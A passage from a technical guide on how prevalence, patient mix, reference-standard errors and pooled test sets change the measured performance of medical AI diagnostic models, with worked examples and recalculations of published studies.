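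Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, calculate the net benefit of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women who had surgery, 434 had cancer. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the women with cancer and 164 women with benign tumours. The net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.44. The highest possible value is the prevalence, here 0.49, which a model would reach by flagging every cancer and no benign tumours.

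For the running example, with the same weight of one ninth and the score cut-off left where the hospital set it, the results are:

| | 30% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.247 | 0.075 | −0.0025 |
| Flag everyone | 0.222 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a prevalence of 1%, using the model at the hospital's cut-off does slightly more harm than ignoring it. Net benefit is positive only when PPV is above t, and here PPV is 8% and t is 10%. A higher cut-off could make the model useful again, so the negative net benefit is a reason to reject the hospital's cut-off at this prevalence, not the model's ranking of patients.

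Some papers divide net benefit by prevalence so that the maximum is always 1. In the running example, this gives 0.82, 0.75 and −0.25. Van Calster and colleagues report that decision scientists object to this standardised form because prevalence affects how much good a model can do. The objection seems right for someone deciding whether to use the model in one clinic, though the standardised form is easier to compare across cohorts.

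Accuracy and F1 can also mislead when prevalence does not change, as they did with ADNEX. Its predicted risks were too low for these women, who had 23% more cancers than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities and kept the 10% threshold, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, while net benefit stayed at 0.44. In the published version of this work, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), F1 is the only one of 32 measures to fail both tests applied. It can score wrong probabilities higher than correct ones, and it mixes statistical performance with usefulness without properly accounting for the consequences of errors.

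### Is the precision-recall area better for rare outcomes?

Many machine-learning researchers would say that the AUC, the area under the ROC curve of sensitivity against the false positive rate, can mislead when cases are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that the ROC plot can deceive readers in this situation because they misread what specificity implies. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still calls the AUC potentially deceptive under severe imbalance, since a large number of false positives can be a small fraction of a huge number of healthy people.

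The running example has this problem too. At a prevalence of 1%, the model raises nearly twelve false alarms for every case it finds, which its AUC of 0.95 does not reflect.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the conclusion that the precision-recall area is therefore the better measure. They show that the two areas can be written in nearly the same form:

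AUC = 1 − average of FPR

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (FPR / share of people flagged)

FPR is the false positive rate (1 − specificity), and both averages are taken over thresholds set at the cases' scores. Apart from the prevalence term, the only difference is the division by the share of people flagged. That share is small at the top of the ranking, so a false positive there is weighted far more heavily than one lower down.

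Suppose a healthy person ranks just above a case, and a better model swaps them. With 300 cases and 700 non-cases, the swap raises the AUC by 1/210,000 wherever the pair sits in the ranking. It raises the precision-recall area more if the pair is near the top. Whether that is desirable depends on the task, not on prevalence alone. A laboratory that can test only a few candidate drugs needs the top of the list to be accurate. In cancer screening, the concern is missed cases, which sit near the bottom, and McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC for that task.

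They also found that choosing a model by its precision-recall area can unfairly favour the group with more disease. In a simulation with two groups, whose prevalences were 5% and 1%, they repeatedly chose whichever change to the model most improved that area. The gains went mostly to the higher-prevalence group, and in the more realistic version of the test the AUC in the other group fell. Results on four real datasets were milder and mixed, though the bias grew with the gap in prevalence. Developers who pool hospital patients with members of the public and choose a model this way would probably favour the hospital patients.

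The claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure for imbalanced data has little support in the literature. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

Their proofs concern the choice between models on one dataset. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested how prevalence affects the measured performance of a single model. They simulated 10,000 people at a time, with one case for every 1, 9 or 99 non-cases, and drew scores from the same distributions each time, which is a pure prevalence shift. Over 1,000 repetitions, the typical AUC stayed the same, but the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically.

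No simple correction removed the effect of prevalence on precision-recall area. In the running example, the model ranks people equally well at all three prevalences. Dividing its precision-recall area by the prevalence gives 3, 7.6 and 40, as if the model improved enormously when the disease became rare. Subtracting the prevalence instead gives 0.60, 0.66 and 0.39, which rises and then falls.

Defenders of the AUC disagree about whether to use only part of it. For users who care mostly about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUC that covers only false positive rates up to, say, 10%. Van Calster and colleagues advise against both the partial AUC and the precision-recall area, because the lowest acceptable specificity itself depends on prevalence. Flores and colleagues criticise the full AUC because it describes how a score would perform if it were ideally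 calibrated, so it can overstate how reliable the actual predictions are.

There is a strong case against using the precision-recall area to compare a hospital cohort with a population cohort. It can drop from 0.90 to 0.40 when only prevalence changes, so it cannot show whether the model has generalised. An AUC alone does hide the burden of false alarms, as supporters of the precision-recall area argue, but a PPV at a stated threshold and prevalence shows that burden more directly.

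### Published drops in PPV, recalculated

In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed prospective studies of ECG models that detect a low ejection fraction, the sign of a weak heart. Positive predictive values (PPVs) were 4.9% and 6.9% among outpatients, compared with 32.0% to 83.3% in cohorts the review describes as higher-prevalence. The review does not list the prevalences, but solving Bayes' theorem for prevalence recovers most of them.

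| People tested | Ejection fraction that counted as low | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, at the hospital that developed the model | 35% or less | 92.6% | 93.8% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Outpatients, elsewhere | 35% or less | 63.6% | 93.7% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 6,008 patients with an echocardiogram within a year | 35% or less | 82.5% | 86.8% | 32.0% | 7% |
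| 1,129 hospital inpatients | 50% or less | 76.0% | 85.2% | 34.2% | 9% |
| 343 patients already flagged by the model | 50% or less | not given | not given | 71.1% | cannot be calculated |
| 100 pregnant or recently pregnant women | below 45% | 100% | 98.9% | 83.3% | 5% |

The difference in prevalence fully explains the gap in PPV between the outpatients in the first row and the 6,008 patients. The outpatient model was the better one at its chosen threshold. At a prevalence of 7%, its sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of about 53%, while the other model's would have given only 3% among the outpatients.

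The highest PPVs have causes other than prevalence. The pregnant women had a lower prevalence than the 6,008 patients or the inpatients, and their PPV of 83.3% reflects very high specificity in a tiny sample, with five true positives and one false positive. A second false positive would have cut it to 71%. The 71.1% in the table covers only flagged patients who went on to have an echocardiogram, and doctors may have ordered the scan for those who seemed most likely to be ill. The definitions of disease also differ, and a cut-off of 50% counts many more people as cases than one of 35%.

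Lin and colleagues also attribute PPVs of 7.3% and 7.6% for intermittent atrial fibrillation to "extremely low prevalence", but poor specificity, 67.5% in one study and 38.4% in the other, is a better explanation. The implied prevalences are about 3% and 5%, at least six times the prevalence of weak hearts among the outpatients. At a prevalence of 5.4%, the running example would have reached a PPV of about 33%.

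The Korean program in the first section had a much lower PPV at health check-ups than among emergency patients, but by the same calculation, the difference in prevalence alone would have lowered it even further. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their emergency-department values, the PPV at check-ups would have been 0.3%, or about one correct alarm in 355. The observed PPV was much higher, at 7.7%, because specificity was higher at check-ups.

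A study of knee scans shows the opposite pattern, a larger loss than the difference in prevalence alone would cause. In *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI*, Aihara, Barros and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect an unusually placed artery that a surgeon might cut. They deliberately enriched their data with such knees, which made up 37.7% of the data overall and 36.5% of the internal test set. In the external test set, from a public hospital, the share was 6.0%.

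| | Internal test | Prevalence alone changed to 6.0% | External test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| Specificity | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.969 |
| PPV | 0.981 | 0.85 | 0.660 |
| F1 | 0.978 | 0.91 | 0.786 |
| AUC | 0.982 | no change | 0.971 |

By this calculation, prevalence accounts for less than half of the fall in either PPV or F1, although Aihara and colleagues attribute both falls to it. The rest comes from a drop in specificity from 0.989 to 0.969, which is small but nearly triples the share of normal knees that the network flags. Small numbers make this split uncertain. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the internal specificity is 0.982, which would give a PPV of 0.78 at the external prevalence, just inside the interval for the observed PPV.

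A change in prevalence may explain only part of a change in the precision-recall area. In *Pediatric Electrocardiogram-Based Deep Learning to Predict Secundum Atrial Septal Defects*, Mayourian, Geggel and colleagues (2024) tested a model that predicts whether a child has a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. Between the internal test set and the emergency department, prevalence fell from 6.9% to 4.9% and the precision-recall area fell from 0.46 to 0.30. That change in prevalence alone would multiply the odds corresponding to each PPV on the curve by 0.70, leaving the area at 0.37 or higher. The AUC also fell, from 0.84 to 0.80, which a change in prevalence alone cannot explain.

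The share of the fall in PPV that prevalence explains also depends on the threshold. At a low threshold, meant for ruling the defect out, PPV fell from 12.8% to 9.0%, and the change in prevalence alone would have lowered it to 9.3%. At a high threshold, PPV fell from 72% to 57%, but the change in prevalence alone would have lowered it only to 64%.

### Which measures change

The table shows the direction in which each measure changes when a disease becomes rarer, starting from a prevalence below 50%, while the model, its cut-off and the characteristics of the cases and non-cases stay the same. For the AUC, sensitivity and specificity, "no change" refers to the expected value, so estimates of AUC and sensitivity are still imprecise in a cohort with few cases.

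| Measure | As prevalence falls | Score of an uninformative model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity | No change | The two add up to 1 |
| AUC | No change | 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) | No change | 0.5 |
| PPV | Falls | The prevalence |
| NPV | Rises | 1 − prevalence |
| Accuracy | Rises if specificity is above sensitivity, falls if it is below | 1 − prevalence, by flagging no one |
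| F1 | Falls | 2 × prevalence / (1 + prevalence), by flagging everyone |
| Precision-recall area | Falls | The prevalence |
| Brier score | Usually falls, which looks like an improvement | Prevalence × (1 − prevalence) |
| Scaled Brier score | Usually falls, and can turn negative if the probabilities are not corrected | 0 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | Falls if the probabilities are not corrected | 1, by giving everyone the local prevalence |
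| Net benefit | Falls | 0 by flagging no one; prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t) by flagging everyone |

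## Checking whether sensitivity and specificity change between settings

The calculations so far kept sensitivity and specificity fixed as the disease became rarer, and many textbooks teach that they do stay fixed. Queen's University's *Effects of Prevalence on Diagnostic Tests*, for example, states that the two measures "are properties of the diagnostic tests themselves" and so do not change from one population to another.

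Sensitivity is calculated only from cases and specificity only from non-cases, so a change in prevalence alone does not affect either. But cases in a hospital usually differ from cases outside it, and so do non-cases. These differences can change both measures even though the model is the same, which is known as the spectrum effect.

### One model, two mixes of patients

Suppose a model flags 95% of people with severe disease but only 60% of those with mild disease. It clears 97% of healthy people but only 75% of people with another condition that resembles the disease.

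| | Share flagged | Hospital | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, as a share of cases | 95% | 80% | 20% |
| Mild, as a share of cases | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| **Sensitivity** | | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Healthy, as a share of non-cases | 3% | 50% | 95% |
| Look-alike condition, as a share of non-cases | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| **Specificity** | | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Overall sensitivity is an average across the kinds of patient, weighted by each kind's share of cases. It is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88 in the hospital and 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.67 in the population. The model therefore misses about one case in eight in the hospital and one in three in the population, even though it is equally accurate in both places for any one kind of patient.

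These changes also affect the predictive values. If prevalence is 30% in the hospital and 1% in the population, a reader who applied the hospital's sensitivity and specificity to the population would expect a PPV of 6% there. The actual PPV would be 14%, because non-cases in the population are healthier and produce fewer false positives. The same reader would expect the model to miss 12 of every 100 cases, but it would miss 33.

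The AUC hardly changes. If the scores of the four kinds of people follow bell curves of equal width, it is 0.95 in the hospital and 0.94 in the population. It stays similar because cases and non-cases both score lower in the population, which makes cases harder to detect and non-cases easier to rule out. Lowering the cut-off until the model again caught 88% of cases would give a specificity of 0.84, close to the hospital's 0.86. Similar AUCs in two settings are therefore no evidence that a model's sensitivity at a clinic's cut-off is the same in both.

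The severity of cases affects the sensitivity of real models. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* describes an ECG model for detecting a narrowed heart valve. The model missed 17% of severe cases and 32% of moderate ones. At those rates, its sensitivity would be 0.80 if 80% of cases were severe and the rest moderate, and 0.71 if only 20% were severe.

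Screening a community can find very mild cases. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* reports on a survey of 9,914 people in rural South Africa, 99 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. Almost four in five of these 99 had no symptoms, and a radiologist judged 19 of their chest X-rays normal.

The effect of look-alike conditions can be even larger. *Accuracy of digital chest x-ray analysis with artificial intelligence software* tested qXR, Qure.ai's program for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays, on two groups of inpatients at one hospital in Lima. Among 387 patients with a cough or risk factors for tuberculosis, specificity was 0.32, meaning the program wrongly flagged 219 of the 322 without the disease. Among 191 patients with neither, specificity was above 0.90. The second group had only one confirmed case, too few to tell whether sensitivity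 also changed.

### Diseases defined by a cut-off

Severity and look-alike conditions often vary together, because many diseases are one end of a continuous scale. The Korean ECG studies counted an ejection fraction of 40% or less as disease. Patients at 39% and 41% fall on opposite sides of that cut-off, but their hearts are almost the same, and no ECG model could reliably tell them apart. The share of people near the cut-off therefore affects both sensitivity and specificity. The figures in the table are invented.

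| Ejection fraction | Share flagged | Hospital patients | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 99% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 30% to 40% | 75% | 20% | 0.9% |
| 41% to 50% | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| Above 50% | 1% | 45% | 94% |
| **Prevalence** | | 30% | 1% |
| **Sensitivity** | | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| **Specificity** | | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Prediction models tend to have lower sensitivity in population cohorts than in hospital cohorts, because most cases outside the hospital barely meet the diagnostic cut-off and the model misses more of them. Specificity tends to be higher, since most people without the condition are far from the cut-off and are more often correctly ruled out.

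Brenner and Gefeller analysed this situation in 1997 and found that sensitivity can depend on prevalence about as strongly as PPV does. Usher-Smith and colleagues used a similar approach in their simulations. They gave each person a true value, such as fasting blood sugar, counted anyone at 7 or above as a case, and let the test measure that value with some error. As they raised and lowered the population's average, sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30% and likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

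Sensitivity and specificity varied with the distribution of true values, even at the same prevalence. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when the true values formed a single bell curve. When they formed two separate humps with few people in between, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. A case-control study that takes its cases from a hospital and its controls from the community can produce a two-humped distribution like this.

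### Errors in the confirming test

Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig, in *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, distinguish real changes in sensitivity and specificity from artefacts. If disease is milder in one setting, the model misses more of the cases there, so its sensitivity really is lower. An imperfect reference standard (the confirming test that decides who counts as a case) can make sensitivity and specificity appear to differ between settings when they don't.

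Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 0.85 and a true specificity of 0.90. Suppose also that the confirming test detects 90% of cases and wrongly diagnoses 2% of non-cases, and that its errors are independent of the model's.

| | 30% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of confirmed "cases" who are really healthy | 5% | 69% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Apparent specificity | 0.87 | 0.90 |

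If the confirming test wrongly diagnoses 2% of healthy people, this has little effect on measured sensitivity when nearly a third of patients have the disease. When only 1% have it, most of the people the test labels as cases are healthy. The model correctly leaves most of them unflagged, but the study counts each one as a missed case, which lowers the measured sensitivity. However, if the model and the confirming test tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement makes the model look better than it is.

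Choosing between two reasonable reference standards can also change which cases count as disease. In *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis*, software that reads chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 to 0.82 when the reference was a suspicious lesion on PET–CT, a much more detailed scan. The AUC was 0.86 to 0.89 when only lesions that a sputum test eventually confirmed counted as disease. People with confirmed disease had more lesions, which made their disease easier to see on an X-ray. If a hospital study used one of these standards and a community study used the other, the AUC could differ for that reason alone.

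### When the predictor affects who sees a doctor

Sensitivity and specificity also change when the finding under study is part of the reason people seek care. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people have a lung disease, and 60% of those with the disease have a cough, compared with 10% of those without it. Whether or not they have the disease, 80% of people with a cough see a doctor, compared with 20% of people without one.

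| | Whole population | People who see a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with / without a cough | 120 / 80 | 96 / 16 |
| Non-cases with / without a cough | 980 / 8,820 | 784 / 1,764 |
| Prevalence | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Sensitivity of a cough | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Specificity of a cough | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| PPV of a cough | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Odds ratio | 13.5 | 13.5 |

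The odds ratio is the odds of disease in people with a cough divided by the odds in people without one. *The Effects of Disease Verification and Referral* (Knottnerus, 1987) showed that this kind of selection raises sensitivity and lowers specificity and the likelihood ratio, but does not change the predictive values or the odds ratio. The textbook rule is the reverse, with predictive values changing while sensitivity and specificity stay fixed.

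The next step, referral to hospital, is harder to analyse because it depends on the symptom and on what the general practitioner has already found out about the disease. Knottnerus concluded that researchers cannot easily correct for this selection. The same selection can affect an AI model that reads ECGs if general practitioners refer patients because their ECGs look abnormal.

### Results from thousands of studies

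In all of these examples, sensitivity is higher and specificity lower where the disease is more common. Leeflang and colleagues tested this pattern in 2013 with 416 accuracy studies from 23 meta-analyses, each covering a different test. For each meta-analysis, they modeled sensitivity and specificity with each study's prevalence as a covariate. They found a statistically significant association with prevalence in eight of the 23. Specificity was lower at higher prevalence in all eight, but sensitivity was significantly associated with prevalence in only two, where it was higher at higher prevalence.

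On average across all 23, each extra percentage point of prevalence lowered specificity by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on where it started. A test with a specificity of 0.90 at a prevalence of 1% would have a specificity of about 0.83 at 31%. Individual tests varied far more. For CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence went from 25% to 82%.

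Murad and colleagues (2023) analysed a much larger set of 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses in Cochrane reviews, which follow a common set of methods. They ranked the studies within each meta-analysis by prevalence and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter, adjusting for the type of test, medical specialty, setting and risk of bias. The odds that a test would detect a case were 1.47 times as high in the top quarter (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.58), while the odds that it would correctly give a non-case a negative result were 0.47 times as high (0.44 to 0.51). With these ratios, a sensitivity of 0.80 in the bottom quarter would rise to about 0.85 in the top quarter, and a specificity of 0.90 would fall to about 0.81.

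Both groups of researchers treat prevalence as a stand-in for the kinds of patients in a study, which papers often describe poorly. Neither analysis implies that prevalence itself causes the change.

Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, compared settings directly. They searched for reviews with at least three studies of a test in patients referred to a specialist and at least three in patients without a referral. Only nine reviews qualified, covering 13 tests and 156 studies. Seven of the tests were symptoms or signs, such as weight loss as a sign of bowel cancer. Median prevalence was 32% in referred patients and 19% in those without a referral.

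None of the 13 tests had the expected combination of lower sensitivity and higher specificity in non-referred patients. Seven had higher sensitivity and lower specificity there, two were higher on both measures, and four were lower on both, though some of the differences were close to zero. All seven symptoms and signs were more sensitive in non-referred patients, by between 0.03 and 0.30. The other tests varied in direction:

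| Test and condition | Sensitivity, non-referred minus referred | Specificity, non-referred minus referred |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid test for influenza A | +0.21 | −0.01 |
| Short memory and thinking test for dementia | +0.10 | −0.07 |
| Stool test for bowel disease, lower cut-off | −0.07 | −0.19 |
| Stool test for bowel disease, higher cut-off | −0.11 | No difference |
| Ultrasound for sinusitis | −0.22 | −0.07 |
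| Rapid test for streptococcal sore throat | Similar | Similar |

The paper's specificity figures for symptoms and signs are inconsistent. The abstract gives differences from −0.12 to +0.03, but in the results section specificity was lower in non-referred patients for five of the seven, by between 0.01 and 0.31. The largest gap was for fits of coughing as a sign of whooping cough.

An earlier conference abstract by Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, *The variation of diagnostic accuracy across different healthcare settings*, also gives 0.31 for coughing fits. This doesn't confirm the figure, because the team evidently revised its estimates after the abstract, and the 0.31 could be left over from the older version. The earlier analysis covered 12 tests, and its largest difference in sensitivity was 0.21, compared with 0.30 in the paper. The direction of the difference for coughing fits is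 the same in both, but its size needs to be checked against the pooled estimates in the paper's supplement before it is quoted.

### Why the large studies disagree

Murad and colleagues found that tests were more sensitive where disease was more common, while Vijfschagt and colleagues found symptoms more sensitive in patients who had not been referred. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Vijfschagt and colleagues compared settings regardless of prevalence, while Murad and colleagues compared high-prevalence studies with low-prevalence ones from any setting. The setting was mixed or unclear for 60% of the studies in Murad and colleagues' secondary analysis.

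Prevalence was no higher in referred patients for the three bowel cancer symptoms or the rapid influenza test, so the higher sensitivity of these four tests in non-referred patients doesn't contradict Murad's result. General practitioners treat most influenza and sore throats themselves, so referral doesn't concentrate those cases in hospitals as it does with heart disease.

For the remaining symptoms and signs, Vijfschagt and colleagues suggest another explanation, that general practitioners may record a finding more readily. A patient may die if a general practitioner misses a melanoma, so it makes sense to call a doubtful mole suspicious. Lowering the threshold in this way raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, which was the most common pattern among the 13 tests. The explanation is plausible, but they could not test it because the original studies reported too little about their patients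 and methods.

Milder disease and less experienced examiners are the suggested explanations for the lower sensitivity of ultrasound and the stool test in non-referred patients. This lower sensitivity fits the usual account, but the specificity of the two tests did not rise as that account predicts.

The differences could well be due to chance, too. The melanoma comparison includes only three primary care studies, which were at higher risk of bias than the hospital studies. Among the symptoms and signs, the confidence intervals for the two settings overlapped in every case except loss of smell as a sign of COVID-19. With so few tests, this study is weak evidence against a general tendency, but better evidence that a general tendency can't predict how sensitivity and specificity will change for a particular test.

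The studies also disagree about which measure varies more. Leeflang and colleagues found clearer effects on specificity, while Vijfschagt and colleagues found larger differences in sensitivity, in line with *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation*. The choice of tests may explain the disagreement, because a measure close to 100% has little room to vary. Eight of Vijfschagt's 13 tests had a specificity above 80% in both settings, but none had a sensitivity above 80% in both.

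### What carries over to AI models

Most of this evidence concerns single tests, many of which depend on a doctor's judgement. An explanation based on doctors' thresholds also applies to a model that uses symptoms or impressions recorded by a doctor, because those inputs change with the doctor's habits, but it doesn't apply to a program that reads ECGs with the same fixed cut-off in hospital and general practice.

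The effects of severity, look-alike conditions and imperfect reference standards apply to any model. A model that combines many predictors can also be affected by other differences between hospital and population patients. Age and past illness, for example, may raise the scores of hospital patients whether or not they have the disease. At a fixed cut-off, this raises sensitivity and lowers specificity in the hospital. Other predictors may lower hospital patients' scores, so a pooled odds ratio from studies of single tests does not predict how much a particular model's results will change.

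Few reviews of AI diagnostics compare settings. In *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, Luo and Wang (2026) pooled 14 studies of programs that detect age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, from retinal photographs.

| | Studies | Sensitivity (95% CI) | Specificity (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 9 | 0.88 (0.82 to 0.92) | 0.92 (0.83 to 0.96) |
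| Tertiary hospitals | 5 | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.97) | 0.94 (0.82 to 0.98) |
| p-value for the difference | | 0.08 | 0.73 |

The difference in sensitivity is in the expected direction and would matter to patients, because the share of missed cases would double from 6% to 12%. But a p-value of 0.08 is weak evidence, and this was one of more than a dozen subgroup comparisons. The label "primary" is also doubtful. In their list, Luo and Wang describe only two of the 14 studies as primary care, and one of those took place in rural eye clinics among adults at high risk. Eight of the 14 used images from the Age-Related Eye Disease Study, an American research project, and most of the "primary" group must come from those eight. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about general practice.

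*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* divides its studies by whether the researchers selected the patients. Pooled sensitivity was 0.89 in selected cohorts and 0.85 in unselected ones, and pooled specificity was 0.93 and 0.92. The confidence intervals overlap widely. In both reviews, the groups differ in the programs tested as well as the patients, so even a clear gap would be hard to interpret.

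Tests of a single program in several groups are more informative, and tuberculosis software has often been tested this way. *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* describes a pooled analysis of five community studies in South Africa that used the same version of the program CAD4TB. The AUC was 0.85 in people with symptoms and 0.79 in people without symptoms. Milder disease in the group without symptoms would cause such a difference, but the people without tuberculosis may also have differed between the groups.

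The largest of these tests shows why sensitivity in a healthy population is hard to measure. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, used qXR to screen 52,835 people in Uganda, whether or not they had symptoms. For most of the study, they asked for a sputum sample only from people who scored at least 0.1 out of 1. As a result, 83% of participants had lower scores and no confirming test, so the researchers had to assume how many of them had tuberculosis.

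| Assumed share of low scorers with tuberculosis | Sensitivity at a cut-off of 0.5 | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79.1% | 94.8% | 0.92 |
| 0.3% | 65.6% | 94.8% | 0.83 |

A difference of two people in every thousand lowers sensitivity by more than 13 percentage points but hardly affects specificity. Sung and colleagues conclude that the software is more accurate, and especially more specific, than it seemed in earlier studies limited to people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays. The evidence for higher specificity is strong, but the sensitivity depends mainly on the assumed figure of 0.1%, although they support that choice with data from another Ugandan study that tested everyone.

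The evidence for the Korean ECG program has a similar gap. Its sensitivity seemed as high at health check-ups as in the emergency department, but the check-up estimate is based on only 32 cases, of which the program found 29 (95% confidence interval about 0.75 to 0.98). The program could be missing a fifth of cases at check-ups, and this study would probably not have detected the drop in sensitivity.

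Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend calculating sensitivity and specificity within subgroups to find out whether a change comes from the mix of patients. In the first example, sensitivity is 0.95 for severe cases and 0.60 for mild cases in both settings, so overall sensitivity differs only because the proportion of mild cases differs. The check needs enough people in each subgroup. With 80 mild cases in the population cohort, the 95% confidence interval around 0.60 would run from about 0.49 to 0.71. With only 10, the interval would be too wide to distinguish a sensitivity of 0.60 from one of 0.40 or 0.80.

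## Spotting test sets that inflate accuracy by pooling or enrichment

Instead of testing a model on everyone seen at one clinic, many researchers combine data from several hospitals to get a larger sample, or sample people with and without a rare disease separately. Both practices can make a model look better than it would in any real clinic. They can raise even the AUC, which a difference in prevalence alone would not change.

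### A model that knows only the hospital

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 patients to a test set. Pneumonia affects 34% of patients at hospital A and 1% at hospital B. A model ignores the X-rays and gives every patient at A a score of 0.34 and every patient at B a score of 0.01.

Within either hospital all the scores are equal, so every pair of a case and a non-case is a tie. A tie counts as half a correct ranking, which makes the AUC 0.50 in each hospital. Pooling the patients adds pairs from different hospitals:

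| Case from | Non-case from | Pairs | Ranking | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 340 × 660 = 224,400 | Tie | 112,200 |
| A | B | 340 × 990 = 336,600 | Correct | 336,600 |
| B | A | 10 × 660 = 6,600 | Wrong | 0 |
| B | B | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | Tie | 4,950 |
| Total | | 577,500 | | 453,750 |

The pooled AUC is 453,750 / 577,500, or 0.79, for a model that can't tell any two patients in the same hospital apart.

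Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, separate the chance of correctly ranking two patients from the same centre from the chance of correctly ranking two from different centres. They argue that the same-centre figure is the relevant one when a model guides decisions within a centre, since a doctor there never has to choose between a patient at that centre and one at another. The pooled figure would matter to a health service that put patients from several hospitals on one waiting list, but the service would already know which hospital each patient attended without using a model.

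### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

The best-known real example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), who collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. They trained neural networks on NIH data, Mount Sinai data or both, and tested them on new patients from the same hospitals and on the Indiana data, which they used only for external testing.

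| AUC by training data | NIH patients | Mount Sinai patients | Both pooled | Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| No images, sorting by hospital alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.861 | – |

Sorting by hospital does better here than in the invented example because the NIH test set was more than twice as large as Mount Sinai's, so more of the non-cases came from the hospital with little pneumonia. In roughly three-quarters of the pairs of a case and a non-case in the pooled set, the case came from Mount Sinai and the non-case from the NIH. The network could reach an AUC of 0.931 only by ranking nearly all of those pairs correctly.

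In all three rows for trained networks, the pooled AUC is higher than the AUC in either hospital. This includes the networks trained on only one of the two hospitals, so training on a single hospital does not prevent a pooled test set from inflating the AUC.

Zech and colleagues compared the jointly trained network's pooled AUC of 0.931 with its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana and concluded that it performed worse on external data. This comparison is a misleading measure of lost skill, because the network's AUCs within the two training hospitals were only 0.805 and 0.733. It ranked patients in Indiana about as well as it ranked patients within each training hospital, and its Indiana AUC was higher than that of either network trained on one hospital. Indiana had only 39 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC there runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

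A further experiment gives better evidence that unequal prevalence can lead a network to learn the wrong thing. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall prevalence of 5%. They varied only the split of cases between the hospitals, and therefore the prevalence at each one. The third column below is calculated from those prevalences.

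| Prevalence at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC, both pooled | AUC from hospital alone | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.76 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.71 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.50 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.71 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.76 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on pooled data. It also tended to do worse in Indiana, as expected if it had relied more on recognising the hospital and less on the lungs. The improvement on pooled data is well beyond what chance would explain, but the decline in Indiana is less certain because, with 39 cases, the confidence intervals for the balanced and the most unbalanced networks overlap.

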